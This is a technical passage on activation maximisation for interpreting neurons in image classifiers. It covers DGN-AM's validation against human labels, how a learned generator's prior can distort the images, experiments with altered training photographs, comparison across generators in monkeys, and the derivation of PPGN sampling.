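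The mean-image method gave clearer results than DGN-AM only for neurons in layers 4, 5 and 6 that respond to the faces of people or other animals. Nguyen and colleagues did not explain why. With the successor method, they later obtained recognisable human and dog faces for a face neuron in AlexNet's fifth layer, so the poor faces were probably caused by DGN-AM, not by the neurons. An unclear image therefore does not show that a neuron lacks a clear preference.

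The comparison also bears on an earlier finding by Nguyen and colleagues. With the mean-image method, neurons in fc6 and fc7 often seemed to blend different objects. For one fc6 neuron, the method produced an image of something between a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that most activated the neuron included turtles and divers, but also whales and sharks, so they suggested that it responds to "something underwater". Their clustering might instead have put turtles and divers in the same group, so that the search started from a mixture of the two. They tried two other techniques for tracing a neuron's response back to the image, but neither showed which explanation was right.

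DGN-AM uses no clusters or average photographs, yet its images for fc6 and fc7 also showed blends, so faulty clustering is a less likely explanation. The blends don't prove that the neurons respond to a single abstract idea such as "underwater", because a neuron that responds separately to turtles and divers may be activated most by an image with features of both.

The mean-image study had selected the neurons in this comparison by hand to show variety, so they are weak evidence about the typical hidden neuron. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested AlexNet on a much larger scale in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained*. They made 100 images per neuron with the successor to DGN-AM and showed each set to five or six people, who said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. The sets covered 995 output neurons, all 256 channels of layer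 5 and half of the neurons in fc6 (2,048).

| | Output neurons | Layer 5 | fc6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons for which at least 80% of viewers saw a common object | 59.3% | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| Of these, neurons for which the viewers' answer matched the category of the most activating photograph | 95.4% | 34.1% | 23.3% |

The viewers were told to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. The low figures for hidden neurons therefore mean that few of them produce an object people can name, though some of the others may still clearly prefer a texture, for example. The second row shows why the few hidden neurons that do seem to show an object need caution. Even when viewers agreed on the object, the photograph that activated the neuron most strongly usually belonged to another category.

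### Hidden neurons that people had already labelled

Nguyen and colleagues could also check their images against labels from people who had never seen the images. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) had trained a network with AlexNet's design to sort 2.4 million photographs from the Places collection into 205 kinds of scene, such as "bedroom" and "art gallery". None of the training labels were for objects, yet many of the network's hidden neurons responded to beds, lamps or people.

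To find out what a neuron responded to, Zhou and colleagues covered parts of the photographs that activated it most. They placed a patch of 11 by 11 random pixels at about 5,000 positions on each photograph and recorded how much the activation changed. A large change meant that the covered region mattered to the neuron's response. They used the results to estimate how large an area the neuron responded to, and then cut out the regions that activated it.

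Paid workers then looked at the 60 strongest cut-outs for each neuron, described what the cut-outs had in common and marked any that didn't fit. The label's precision score was the share that fitted. Zhou and colleagues kept the labels that scored above 75%, which left about 60% of the neurons in each layer. In the last convolutional layer, they counted 15 neurons that detected buildings, nine that detected people and six that detected lamps, while 115 of the 256 did not detect objects.

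Nguyen and colleagues ran DGN-AM on neurons in this layer and compared five synthesised images per neuron with five of the highlighted photographs and the workers' label. They judged that the images led to the same conclusions as the labels. The search needed no photographs of scenes, and the generator had never been trained on the Places collection. Comparing synthesised images with the labels gives stronger evidence than comparing two kinds of synthesised image, because the labels came from real photographs. The evidence would be stronger still if people who didn't know the labels had described the synthesised images.

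For neuron 106, DGN-AM seemed to reveal more than the neuron's label, which described television screens. The synthesised images also contained people on television, and Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the neuron responds to the people as well. It may, but the generator could also have learned from photographs that a television usually has a picture on it, and might draw people on a screen whether or not they raise the activation. One could test this by showing the network photographs of blank screens, and of people with no television in sight, but the published evidence consists only of the synthesised images.

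### Other datasets and other designs

The scene network's output neurons gave images of ballrooms, jail cells, picnic areas and other scenes that were about as clear as the images from CaffeNet's output neurons. So a generator trained on ImageNet, where most photographs centre on one object, could produce whole scenes for a classifier trained on different photographs.

The images were reasonable but less sharp for a network that sorts video clips into 101 human activities. It was trained on 13,320 videos and classified each frame separately, then averaged the scores. Nguyen and colleagues give two possible reasons for the lower sharpness. The network's design was a heavily modified version of CaffeNet's, and its videos show people doing things, which is far from ImageNet's usual subject matter. The scene network's results don't show which reason is right, because that network combined new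 subject matter with a familiar design, and its images contained fewer people. The poor faces in the hidden-neuron comparison lend some support to the second reason.

They then varied the network's design while keeping ImageNet as the training data. GoogLeNet has 22 layers, and the correct category was among its five highest scores for 88.9% of images. ResNet-50 has 50 layers and "skip connections", which carry a layer's input past the next few layers. It scored 93.3% on the same measure. Both networks were more accurate than CaffeNet, but their images were less clear, and ResNet-50's were the least clear.

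One explanation is that the generator works best on networks that resemble its encoder, CaffeNet, which supplied both the codes it was trained on and the features used to judge its output. The scene network also produced good images, and it had the same design as CaffeNet but different weights, so if this explanation is right, the resemblance does not require shared weights. The other explanation is that the gradient may become less useful in deeper networks, because it has to pass back through every layer of the target network before it reaches the generator.

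Comparing these three networks doesn't show which explanation is right, because the networks less similar to CaffeNet are also deeper. Training a generator to invert ResNet-50 would help. If ResNet-50's images were still poor with that generator, depth would be the likelier cause. Nguyen and colleagues considered that training a new generator for every network would take too much compute. In the 2019 survey, they add a third difficulty, that networks of different depths often need different search settings.

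Until someone resolves this, DGN-AM is a poor tool for comparing networks. A researcher who saw only the images might conclude that ResNet-50's neurons respond to vaguer things than CaffeNet's, when the generator or the search could have caused the entire difference.

### Following up a clue from the images

A synthesised image can also suggest a hypothesis to test on real data. Nguyen and colleagues made 160-frame videos for a version of the activity network with a recurrent part, which reads the frames in order. Each frame looked sensible, but successive frames did not flow into one another. This could have been a weakness of the method, or it could have meant that the network ignores the order of the frames. To test the second explanation, they shuffled the frames of real videos and found that the network's decisions hardly changed.

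The survey describes a similar case with a network that writes captions. A search for images that would make the network write "A bird is sitting on a branch" produced branches with no birds. Nguyen and colleagues then erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network still described a bird. In both cases, the conclusion no longer depends on the generator, because the decisive test used real videos or an edited photograph.

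### How the images change during training

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a new CaffeNet, saved a copy every 10,000 training steps and used DGN-AM to make images for the same neurons in each copy. For the first 200,000 steps, the images grew clearer as the network's accuracy rose. According to the survey, the images for lower layers tended to settle earlier than those for higher layers.

Early in training, the images for the "swimming trunks" neuron showed people against a blue ocean. By about 300,000 steps, they had gradually shifted to the garment itself. The network plausibly relied first on the usual surroundings of swimming trunks and only later on the trunks. The generator was the same at every stage, so it can't explain the change by itself. Differences between stages are therefore easier to interpret than any single image, where the effects of the neuron and the generator are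 mixed together.

Nguyen and colleagues also looked at networks that had memorised their training data. They trained one on 10% of ImageNet and another on 25%, until both classified every training photograph correctly. On new photographs, their accuracy was 20.2% and 31.5%, compared with 57.4% for a CaffeNet trained on the full collection. All three had the same number of training updates. The images from the two weaker networks were recognisable but worse than those from the fully trained CaffeNet.

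The 2016 paper concludes that the quality of the images reflects, to some extent, how well a network handles new photographs. This can hold only among networks of the same design, since GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 were more accurate than CaffeNet but gave worse images. Even within one design, a more accurate CaffeNet may give better images because it matches the generator more closely, as the encoder was itself a well-trained CaffeNet.

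### Two neurons at once

The simplest way to look for an image that activates two neurons is to maximise the sum of their activations, a₁ + a₂. Nguyen and colleagues found that one neuron often dominates. If the "bell pepper" neuron is easier to activate than the "candle" neuron, the resulting image shows a bell pepper and no candle. The sum does not depend on how the total is divided between the neurons, so the search increases whichever activation is easier to raise.

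They therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two activations:

ŷ = argmax over y of [a₁ + a₂ − λ‖y‖ − γ‖a₁ − a₂‖],

where both activations are measured on the generated image G(y), and γ sets the strength of the new penalty.

Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose that a picture of a pepper gives activations of 60 for "bell pepper" and 5 for "candle", and that a picture with both objects gives 25 for each. Ignoring the penalty on the code, the scores are:

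| | Sum alone (γ = 0) | γ = 0.2 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepper only (60 and 5) | 65 | 54 | 10 |
| Pepper and candle (25 and 25) | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A weak penalty isn't enough, and the mixed picture wins only once γ exceeds about 0.27. The reason becomes clear if one rewrites the objective. While a₁ is the larger activation, the terms for the two neurons equal

(1 − γ)a₁ + (1 + γ)a₂.

The penalty thus shifts weight from the stronger neuron to the weaker one. At γ = 1, the expression is twice the smaller activation, so the stronger neuron has no effect. Above 1, suppressing the stronger neuron increases the expression. This assumes that equal activations mean roughly the same thing for both neurons, which is reasonable for two output neurons of one classifier but much less reasonable for neurons in different layers, whose usual activations may differ greatly in size.

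Nguyen and colleagues paired the neuron for the brambling, a small finch, with many others, and did the same with the "candles" neuron. They sorted the results into four kinds:

| Result | Neurons | Image |
|---|---|---|
| One object takes on the other's colour | Goldfish and brambling | A red brambling |
| The objects merge into something unreal | Gazelle and brambling | A brambling with a gazelle's horns |
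| Both objects share one coherent scene | Dining table and brambling | A brambling on a dining table |
| A new facet of one of the neurons appears | American lobster and candles | People eating lobster from a plate |

The last result is the most useful for understanding neurons. The search found a situation in which lobsters and candles do occur together, rather than a lobster on fire. Similarly, pairing "prison" with "candles" gave the outside of a prison at night. With a single neuron, DGN-AM tends to give nearly the same picture from every random start, so pairing the neuron with different others is one way to get variety. About 30 pairings gave about 30 different pictures for the "candles" neuron.

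But the second neuron also affects what appears in each picture. A brambling on a table doesn't mean that the "brambling" neuron responds more strongly when there is a table, because the other neuron accounts for the table. Pairing is therefore better for finding surroundings in which a neuron still responds than for finding those in which it responds most. In the survey, Nguyen and colleagues list pairing among several techniques for variety that had limited success and added settings to adjust. They also present it as a source of art, and their first two kinds of result are probably more valuable as art.

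### Channels, layers and weighted sets

The program can maximise any quantity f that it can calculate from the network's activations, as long as f has a gradient, so the target doesn't have to be one neuron or two. The generator's part of the calculation is the same for any f.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) set out the main choices of objective in *Feature Visualization*. They worked mostly without a generator, but the same objectives can be used with one.

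- **A channel.** Here f adds up the activations of one filter at every position, so the image shows what the filter responds to wherever it occurs.
- **A layer.** Here f is the sum of the squares of all the activations in the layer, Σaᵢ². Its gradient is Σ2aᵢ · ∂aᵢ/∂y, so the neurons that are already most active have the most influence on the next step. The search exaggerates whatever the layer has begun to respond to. Google's engineers used this objective for the pictures known as DeepDream.
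- **A weighted set.** Here f = Σwᵢaᵢ, where the weights wᵢ say how much each neuron counts. If one thinks of a layer's activations as coordinates in a space with one axis per neuron, the weights define a direction in that space, and a single neuron is the special case in which all the weights but one are zero.

Weighted sets matter because a single neuron may not be the best unit to study. Olah and colleagues show a neuron in GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and cars. They also found that adding a neuron for black and white to one for mosaics gave a black-and-white mosaic, so the meaning of some combinations can be predicted from their parts. Weighted sets chosen at random often seemed meaningful too, though less often than single neurons. Olah and colleagues knew of no good way to choose the sets in advance.

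The weights can also be negative. In the survey, Nguyen and colleagues suggest maximising "impala" while minimising "hartebeest", to see how a network tells the two antelopes apart. With weights of 1 and −1, the objective is a₁ − a₂. It has the same weakness as the softmax probability, because the search can raise it by making the image look less like a hartebeest without making it look more like an impala.

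For larger groups, a weighted sum has the same problem as the sum of two activations, since the neurons that are easiest to activate can supply most of the total. To produce a particular pattern of activity t, it is safer to minimise the distance to it, ‖a(G(y)) − t‖², where a now stands for the whole list of activations. The survey describes an extension of DGN-AM along these lines, in which the target network labelled every region of an image and the method searched for images whose labels matched a chosen map of a building on green grass under a blue sky.

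## Does the image show the neuron's preference or the generator's?

A generator can make an image misleading in two ways. It can add something that the neuron does not respond to, such as the grass under a lawn mower, because the two usually appear together in its training photographs. It can also leave out something that the neuron does respond to, because the generator cannot produce it. The four-pixel example contained both errors. Either way, the image looks natural, so a viewer has little reason to suspect a mistake.

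Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert raised the objection in *Feature Visualization*. They place methods on a spectrum from no prior to real photographs, according to how strongly the prior constrains the image. Learned priors, which are next to the photographs, give the most photorealistic results, but it can be "unclear what came from the model being visualized and what came from the prior". With a strong enough generator, the search becomes much like looking through the training set and has the same ambiguity. Weaker priors avoid this problem, but their images are less connected to how the network behaves in real use.

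Reviewers of the 2016 paper had similar doubts, in reports published by NIPS (2016), the conference that accepted it. One could not tell how much the method was just retrieving training photographs and small variations of them. Another asked what the method offered over choosing the photographs that activate a neuron most.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) still describes the neuron's and the generator's contributions as difficult to distinguish. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that hand-designed priors may also introduce biases. Researchers have also shown, by proof and demonstration, that feature visualisation can mislead even without a generator.

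### How a prior can outweigh the neuron

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, put the problem in terms of probability. Let p(c|x) be the probability that the classifier gives to category c for an image x, and let p(x) be a learned estimate of how probable the image is in the first place. The search then maximises

log p(c|x) + log p(x).

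If both models are accurate, this sum equals log p(x|c) plus a constant, by Bayes' rule. The search is therefore for the most probable image of the category, which may not be the one the classifier responds to most strongly.

The classifier may have little influence on which image the search favours. The first term is a log probability, so it can never exceed zero. Suppose that the classifier is 90% sure of image A and 99.99% sure of image B. The first term is only about 0.105 higher for B (using natural logarithms), so A still scores higher overall if the prior rates it 12% more probable. Priors often differ by far more than that between two images. DGN-AM usually maximises the raw score, which has no upper limit, so the neuron keeps more influence. But with any objective, the search can only find images that the generator can produce.

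In the extreme case, the prior has overfitted, so it gives a high probability only to images very like its training images. The search then mostly maximises the prior and can hide the classifier's faults. For example, if a classifier labelled anything yellow as a school bus, a search with a weak prior might produce plain yellow shapes and expose the fault, but a search with a strong prior would produce a school bus, which is also yellow, and the classifier would appear to work well.

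Montavon and colleagues conclude that the right strength for the prior depends on the purpose. For checking a model, they recommend a prior that is slightly too weak, and suggest that one favouring natural colours may be enough. For learning about a category the model already recognises correctly, they consider a weak prior riskier than a strong one, because the resulting image may be far from any real example.

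Another experiment compared three priors on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. One penalised distance from the average digit, one was a learned estimate of p(x), and the third was a generator. Only the two learned priors gave sharp, realistic digits, but the network classified all the resulting images with full certainty, so the realism is not evidence about the network.

A reviewer of the 2016 paper made much the same point about neurons. Nguyen and colleagues had reported no correlation between a neuron's activation and how recognisable its image was. The reviewer asked why more recognisable images should then count as progress in understanding the neuron. The reviewer cited research on a grasshopper's auditory neuron, whose most preferred sounds would lie entirely outside the animal's natural environment, so a search confined to natural sounds would miss them. But those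 sounds may reveal little about what the neuron does in the grasshopper's ordinary life, and the reviewer thought the neuron's responses to natural inputs mattered more.

### Networks trained on altered photographs

Nguyen and colleagues tested the objection by training networks on unnatural images. If the generator always imposes whole objects, natural colours and sharp textures, it should do so even for a neuron that has learned to respond to something else.

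They trained three new networks with CaffeNet's design, each to distinguish 2,000 classes. The first 1,000 classes contained ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the other 1,000 contained altered ones. Each network had a different alteration:

- For the first network, they cut each photograph into quarters and put the quarters back together in a random order.
- For the second, they reordered the colour channels from red, green, blue (RGB) to blue, red, green (BRG). On a normal screen this turns red objects green, grass blue and the sky red.
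- For the third, they applied a Gaussian blur with a radius of 3, which removes fine detail.

They then ran DGN-AM on output neurons from both halves of each network, using the usual fc6 generator, which had been trained only on ordinary photographs.

For neurons trained on ordinary photographs, the images often had coherent structure, realistic colours and sharp detail. For the other neurons, the images showed cut-up objects in the first network, objects in BRG colours in the second, and objects missing fine detail in the third, as in the image for "cardoon", a thistle-like plant. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the images closely reflect what the neurons learned, and that the generator is not the only source of structure, colour and sharpness.

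A strength of the design is that each network contains its own comparison. Both halves share the generator and most of the network, so the difference between an ordinary image and its altered counterpart must come from what the neurons learned. This matters most for the blurred network, because blurry images alone would be weak evidence. A poorly trained network can produce them too, but this network also produced sharp images for its ordinary neurons.

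In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe a practical use for the colour result. If a bug reordered the colour channels of every image before the network received it, the network would learn from the reordered images, and its accuracy might not reveal the bug. Activation maximisation could reveal it, because the synthesised images would have the wrong colours.

The survey also concedes the general objection that a powerful prior may raise the risk of misleading images, since a visual feature could come from the prior, the target network or both. It responds with the altered-image experiment, and Nguyen and colleagues say they were surprised by how many unrealistic images the generator could produce.

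### Whole buses and parts of buses

The second experiment looked at neurons whose images lacked a complete, centred object. The dog neurons' images showed patches of fur, for example, and the "school bus" neuron's image showed a bus at the edge of the frame. Either the generator could not draw these objects whole, or the neurons did not favour whole objects.

Nguyen and colleagues chose five categories whose images had this problem. They call a picture canonical if it shows the object in a standard, complete view, for example a dog standing on four legs. They moved each category's canonical training photographs into a new class and left the rest in the original class. They used data augmentation, which makes altered copies of existing photographs, to bring each of the ten classes up to about 1,300 images. With the rest of ImageNet, this made 1,005 classes, which they trained a new network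 to distinguish.

They made nine images for each of the ten neurons. The neurons trained on canonical photographs now produced images of an entire school bus with wheels and windows, a standing Irish terrier, and a tabby cat standing and facing the viewer. The neurons trained on the remaining photographs produced images much like the original images. So the generator could draw a whole bus, and the original images lacked one for some other reason.

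To support their view that the training photographs were responsible, Nguyen and colleagues counted the canonical ones in the five problem categories and in five categories that had given whole objects from the start:

| Images often lacked a canonical view | Canonical photographs | Images often showed a canonical view | Canonical photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 2% | Joystick | 19% |
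| Tabby cat | 3% | Lipstick | 29% |
| Irish terrier | 4% | Table lamp | 31% |
| Hartebeest | 6% | Beacon | 39% |
| Cup | 18% | Brambling | 49% |

The pattern fits their explanation, except that cups and joysticks have almost the same share of canonical photographs and fall on opposite sides. That share therefore can't be the whole explanation. Variation among the remaining photographs may also matter, since a neuron that responds to many different views has no single preferred view.

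The new classes were also very small before augmentation. If the original school bus class had about 1,300 photographs, as is typical of ImageNet, then only about 26 were canonical, and each would have needed about 50 copies. A neuron trained on so few photographs may have learned those particular pictures more than the general look of a bus. The finding that the generator can draw whole buses still holds, but this neuron is a poor model of an ordinary neuron.

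### What the two experiments leave open

Both experiments are good evidence that optimising for a neuron can make the generator produce images unlike its usual output. They are much weaker evidence against the other half of the objection, that the generator adds things that don't affect the neuron's activation.

Each network contained an ordinary brambling class and an altered one, and the alteration was the only systematic difference between them. A neuron that ignored it would have confused the two classes, so training pushed the neurons to respond to it strongly. The grass under a lawn mower may be different. If grass neither raises nor lowers the "lawn mower" neuron's activation, nothing in the search opposes the generator's tendency to draw it. The brambling experiment can't show whether this happens, because it tested only features that the neurons strongly prefer.

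Nguyen and colleagues conclude from the cut-up photographs that ordinary classifiers learn the overall structure of objects. But the test network was trained so that its ordinary "brambling" neuron responded less to cut-up bramblings, and it learned something about overall structure from that training. CaffeNet was never trained to make that distinction, so its own dog neurons, described earlier, are more relevant. The same generator produced patches of fur for them and complete objects for other neurons, so it does not complete every object regardless of the neuron.

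An image's structure can change with the generator as well as with the neuron. When Nguyen and colleagues compared codes from different layers, they got repeated fragments from convolutional layers and coherent objects from fully connected ones, although the target network was the same throughout. They compared the images by eye and did not report which activated the neurons more. If the whole objects did, the neurons plausibly respond to whole objects and the searches with convolutional codes failed to find any.

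Nguyen and colleagues also judged the altered-image and canonical-pose results by eye, and both experiments covered only output neurons in networks with the same design as the encoder. Hidden neurons may be harder to visualise. DGN-AM produced poor faces for some of them, and these images probably leave out something the neurons respond to.

### Removing a feature and measuring the activation

A more direct check is to edit the synthesised image. To test whether the grass affects the "lawn mower" neuron, one could replace it with bare concrete, run both versions through the target network and compare the neuron's activations. If the activation falls, the grass was contributing to it. If it stays the same, the grass had no effect, and if it rises, the generator added the grass even though it lowered the activation.

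Replacing the grass can leave a grey hole or a hard edge, which can also change the activation. Two precautions are to erase an area of the same size elsewhere in the image for comparison and to try several replacements for the grass. Even then, the result applies only to that image, because a neuron might respond to grass under a mower but not under a dog.

Zhou and colleagues had already used this kind of test on real photographs, and Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had used it on fooling images. The 2016 paper did not apply it to its own synthesised images, though doing so would have addressed the part of the objection that the altered photographs leave open. For example, the test could have helped to settle whether neuron 106 responds to the people on its television screens.

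One can also test the generator separately by giving it the code of a photograph that shows a mower on concrete. If it returns a mower on grass, it probably cannot separate mowers from grass, and grass in a synthesised image is weak evidence that the neuron responds to grass. If it returns a mower on concrete, the search could have left the grass out, but this does not prove that the neuron responds to grass, since the generator may still draw it by default.

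### Repeating the search with a second generator

If two different generators produce the same feature for one neuron, the feature is less likely to be an artifact of either generator. Wang and Ponce (2026) made this comparison in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, for neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys and for units in artificial networks. In the monkeys, they replaced the activation with the firing rate at a recording site, which usually came from a small group of neurons.

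Wang and Ponce's first generator was the fc6 generator from DGN-AM, which they call DeePSim. The second was BigGAN, a later GAN also trained on ImageNet, but with category labels. It takes a code of 256 numbers, half of which determine the category while the rest vary things like pose. BigGAN's images are much more realistic. It scored about 10 on the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the overall statistics of a set of images with those of real photographs (lower is closer), while DeePSim scored about 197. But when they tried to reconstruct randomly chosen photographs, DeePSim's reconstructions were far more faithful. BigGAN tended to produce something like an object whatever the photograph showed.

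They ran both searches in each session, alternating the images, and kept 154 sessions from two monkeys. The results depended on the brain area. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, the DeePSim search significantly raised the firing rate in all ten sessions and the BigGAN search in none. In the posterior inferotemporal cortex, a later area involved in recognising objects, the two succeeded almost equally often, in 67 and 65 of 106 sessions.

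The V1 result shows that a realistic generator can fail to produce what a neuron prefers. BigGAN's final images might still look like convincing objects, so researchers can tell only from the firing rate that the search failed. They should report the activation with each image, preferably alongside the activation that another method achieved for the same neuron.

Where both searches succeeded, the images usually looked different overall but shared local features. At one site in the inferotemporal cortex, DeePSim produced a brown curved surface, and BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass, its neck curved in a similar way. The two sets of images caused similar firing rates, so the shared curve is a good candidate for what the neurons respond to, and the bird and grass were evidently not needed to reach that rate. Someone who had seen only the BigGAN image could easily have concluded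 that the site responds to birds.

Wang and Ponce also measured the resemblance by comparing the images' features in a trained network. Pairs made for the same site had an average similarity of 0.414, compared with 0.397 for pairs from different sites. The difference is statistically significant but only about a fifth of the typical spread between pairs, so most of what this measure captures in an image does not identify the site. In a second analysis, they used AlexNet's features at each position in the images to predict the firing rate. This produced maps of the important regions statistically, without removing anything from the images. The two generators' maps had a median correlation of 0.13 for the same site and 0.004 for different sites.

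In the artificial networks, images for the same unit again resembled each other more than images for different units. DeePSim reached higher activations than BigGAN in every layer tested, including the final layer that classifies objects. Wang and Ponce attribute this to such networks' preference for texture. It would also be expected if BigGAN, the more realistic generator, cannot produce some of the patterns the units respond to.

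Both generators were trained on ImageNet, so they may share some biases, such as putting grass under certain animals, and comparing them would not reveal those. They also differ in design, training and type of code, and Wang and Ponce did not establish which of these differences matters most. They still recommend using several generators, to avoid mistaking one generator's peculiarities for a neuron's preferences.

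They cite the 2016 images of cut-up and recoloured objects as evidence that DeePSim can produce images unlike the photographs it was trained on, but they are not certain how well BigGAN can do the same. The altered-image result comes from DeePSim, which is rather permissive, so anyone using a more realistic generator would need to repeat the experiment with it.

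## Sampling many images per neuron, 2017

DGN-AM's images looked natural, but runs from different random codes tended to produce nearly the same picture. For the "cardoon" neuron, they produced a close-up of one plant against a green background, varying only in small details such as the angle of view and whether the plant had two flowers or three. In their paper on the successor method, Nguyen and colleagues point out that these images closely match the nine training photographs that activate the neuron most. Cardoon photographs picked at random are much more varied.

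DGN-AM searches for the code with the highest activation. If there is one best code, a good search should find it from any starting point, so in one sense the search was working properly. But someone who saw only the results could conclude that the neuron responds only to close-ups.

Earlier attempts to get more varied images still maximised the neuron's activation but changed the search. In 2015, Wei and colleagues blocked some of the paths along which the gradient travels back through the network, but according to Nguyen and colleagues' mean-image study, this showed only two facets per output neuron. The mean-image method needed photographs and a preset number of facets. Another option is to penalise an image for resembling another, but Nguyen and colleagues ask in their 2019 survey how different the two should be and how to measure the difference.

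Plug and Play Generative Networks (PPGN), the successor to DGN-AM, samples many images for a neuron instead of searching for a single best one. Realistic images that activate the neuron should come up most often. The method is called "plug and play" because its parts are separate, so a user can swap in a different target network without retraining the generator.

### A distribution instead of a maximum

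Let x be an image and c the category whose output neuron is the target. Nguyen and colleagues start from the joint probability of an image and a category, which splits into two factors:

p(x, c) = p(x) · p(c|x).

The prior p(x) is the probability of the image, whatever it shows. The condition p(c|x) is the probability that the target network assigns to the category. An image scores well only if both factors are reasonably high. Coloured static that the network classifies as a cardoon has a high p(c|x) but a tiny p(x), while a good photograph of a dog has a high p(x) but a tiny p(c|x).

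With the category fixed, Bayes' rule gives the distribution of images to draw from:

p(x|c) = p(x) · p(c|x) / p(c).

Montavon and colleagues' formula, discussed earlier, is the logarithm of the same product. They looked for the image that maximises it, whereas PPGN is meant to draw images with probability proportional to the product.

The program cannot draw from this distribution directly, so it builds a chain of images, each a slightly altered copy of the one before. The classic method, the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, makes a random change and compares the probabilities of the new and old images. If the new image is less probable, the program may reject it and keep the old one, and a larger drop in probability makes rejection more likely. Over a long enough run, each image appears in the chain in proportion to its probability. But random changes explore the possible images slowly, and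 the comparison requires a value for p(x), which is often impossible to calculate.

A refinement called the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm deals with the slowness. It adds a step towards higher probability to each random change:

x(t+1) = x(t) + (σ²/2) · ∂log p(x(t))/∂x(t) + N(0, σ²),

where N(0, σ²) is random noise with variance σ². This version still has the accept-or-reject test. However, as the steps get smaller, the probability of acceptance approaches one, so Nguyen and colleagues leave the test out and accept every step. That makes their sampler approximate.

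To apply the rule to p(x|c), they take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The term for p(c) disappears because it does not depend on the image. They also give each remaining part its own multiplier:

x(t+1) = x(t) + ε₁ · ∂log p(x(t))/∂x(t) + ε₂ · ∂log p(c|x(t))/∂x(t) + N(0, ε₃²).

- The ε₁ term is for realism. It moves the image towards a more typical image of any kind.
- The ε₂ term is the condition. It moves the image towards one that the target network assigns to the category with higher probability.
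- The ε₃ term is noise, which moves the image about so that the chain can reach different results.

In the exact algorithm, ε₁ and ε₂ would both equal ε₃²/2. Nguyen and colleagues set the three separately because this gave better images, and they acknowledge that the chain then samples from a slightly different distribution. The ratio of ε₂ to ε₁ sets the balance between the neuron and the prior, which earlier methods left implicit. Making ε₂ twice as large as ε₁, for example, has the same effect on the direction of each step as squaring p(c|x), which favours the neuron.

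### Earlier methods as settings of the same rule

The older methods can be described by their values of (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃). Here ε₁ multiplies the prior's term and ε₂ the neuron's, while the 2019 survey lists these two in the reverse order. A search over pixels with no prior has the values (0, 1, 0). This is equivalent to treating all images as equally probable, because a constant p(x) has zero gradient. The search produces fooling images.

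A search that penalises the squared norm of the pixels corresponds to (λ, 1, 0), where λ is a small positive number. As with codes, the penalty amounts to a normal prior centred on zero. Blurring, jitter and the other hand-designed priors also take the place of the realism term, though some do not correspond to any formula for p(x).

DGN-AM also uses (λ, 1, 0), but applies it to the code. The generator always makes the same image from the same code, so a prior on codes y can replace the prior on images, and the distribution becomes p(y) · p(c|y). DGN-AM's p(y) is the hand-made prior described earlier, a norm penalty with clipping.

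All these methods have ε₃ = 0, so they add no noise. Their images can vary only with the starting point, and DGN-AM produced much the same image from different starting points.

### Raw activation or probability?

The rule also specifies how to measure the neuron's response. DGN-AM maximised the raw score, but the condition term calls for the logarithm of the softmax probability. The difference matters for lookalike categories such as the hartebeest and the impala. In the following invented example, all other categories have negligible scores:

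| | "Hartebeest" score | "Impala" score | Probability of "hartebeest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 30 | 31 | 27% |
| Image B | 28 | 20 | 99.97% |

A search for the highest raw "hartebeest" score ranks image A higher, although the network would classify it as an impala, while a search for the highest probability ranks image B higher. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues call images like B selective, because they activate the target neuron more than any other neuron in its layer.

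Simonyan and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, thought that maximising the probability gave poor images because it can rise merely when other scores fall. Nguyen and colleagues suspect a different cause, which appears in the derivatives. Write aᵢ for the raw score of category i and sᵢ for its softmax probability:

| Quantity to maximise | Its derivative |
|---|---|
| Raw score | ∂aᵢ/∂x |
| Probability | sᵢ · (∂aᵢ/∂x − Σⱼ sⱼ · ∂aⱼ/∂x) |
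| Logarithm of the probability | ∂aᵢ/∂x − Σⱼ sⱼ · ∂aⱼ/∂x |

The last two differ only by the factor sᵢ. If the network gives the category a probability of one in a million at the start of a search, this factor makes the gradient a million times weaker, and the search hardly moves. Taking the logarithm removes the factor. Nguyen and colleagues report that this version works well and recommend it for future research.

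Nguyen and colleagues' good results are evidence against Simonyan and colleagues' explanation, since the logarithm can also rise when other scores fall. The evidence is not conclusive, because Nguyen and colleagues also used a much stronger prior than anyone had in 2013.

Selective images have a cost of their own. When only the two antelopes have appreciable probabilities, and s is the probability of "hartebeest", the third derivative simplifies to

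(1 − s) · (∂a_hartebeest/∂x − ∂a_impala/∂x).

Anything that raises both scores equally, such as a generic antelope's body, cancels out. A selective image therefore shows what distinguishes the neuron from its neighbours, but it can under-represent features that strongly activate the neuron and also activate its neighbours. The raw score is better for finding everything that activates the neuron.

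### A realism gradient from a denoising network

The realism term requires the gradient of log p(x), but no one has a formula for the probability of a photograph. So PPGN estimates the gradient with a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove noise added to its input.

If training minimises squared error, the best output for a noisy input is the average of all the originals that could have produced it, weighted by how likely each one is. When images are more common on one side of the input than on the other, this average lies towards that side, so the network's correction points towards more probable images.

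Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, proved that the size of the correction is informative too. Let r(x) be the output of the best possible denoiser for noise with variance σ². As σ approaches zero,

(r(x) − x)/σ² → ∂log p(x)/∂x.

One can check this on a one-dimensional normal distribution with mean 10 and variance 4. At x = 12, the true gradient of the log probability is (10 − 12)/4 = −0.5. The best denoiser moves x towards the mean by a fraction σ²/(4 + σ²) of the distance. For σ² = 1, it returns 11.6, which gives an estimate of −0.4. For σ² = 0.01, the estimate is −0.499.

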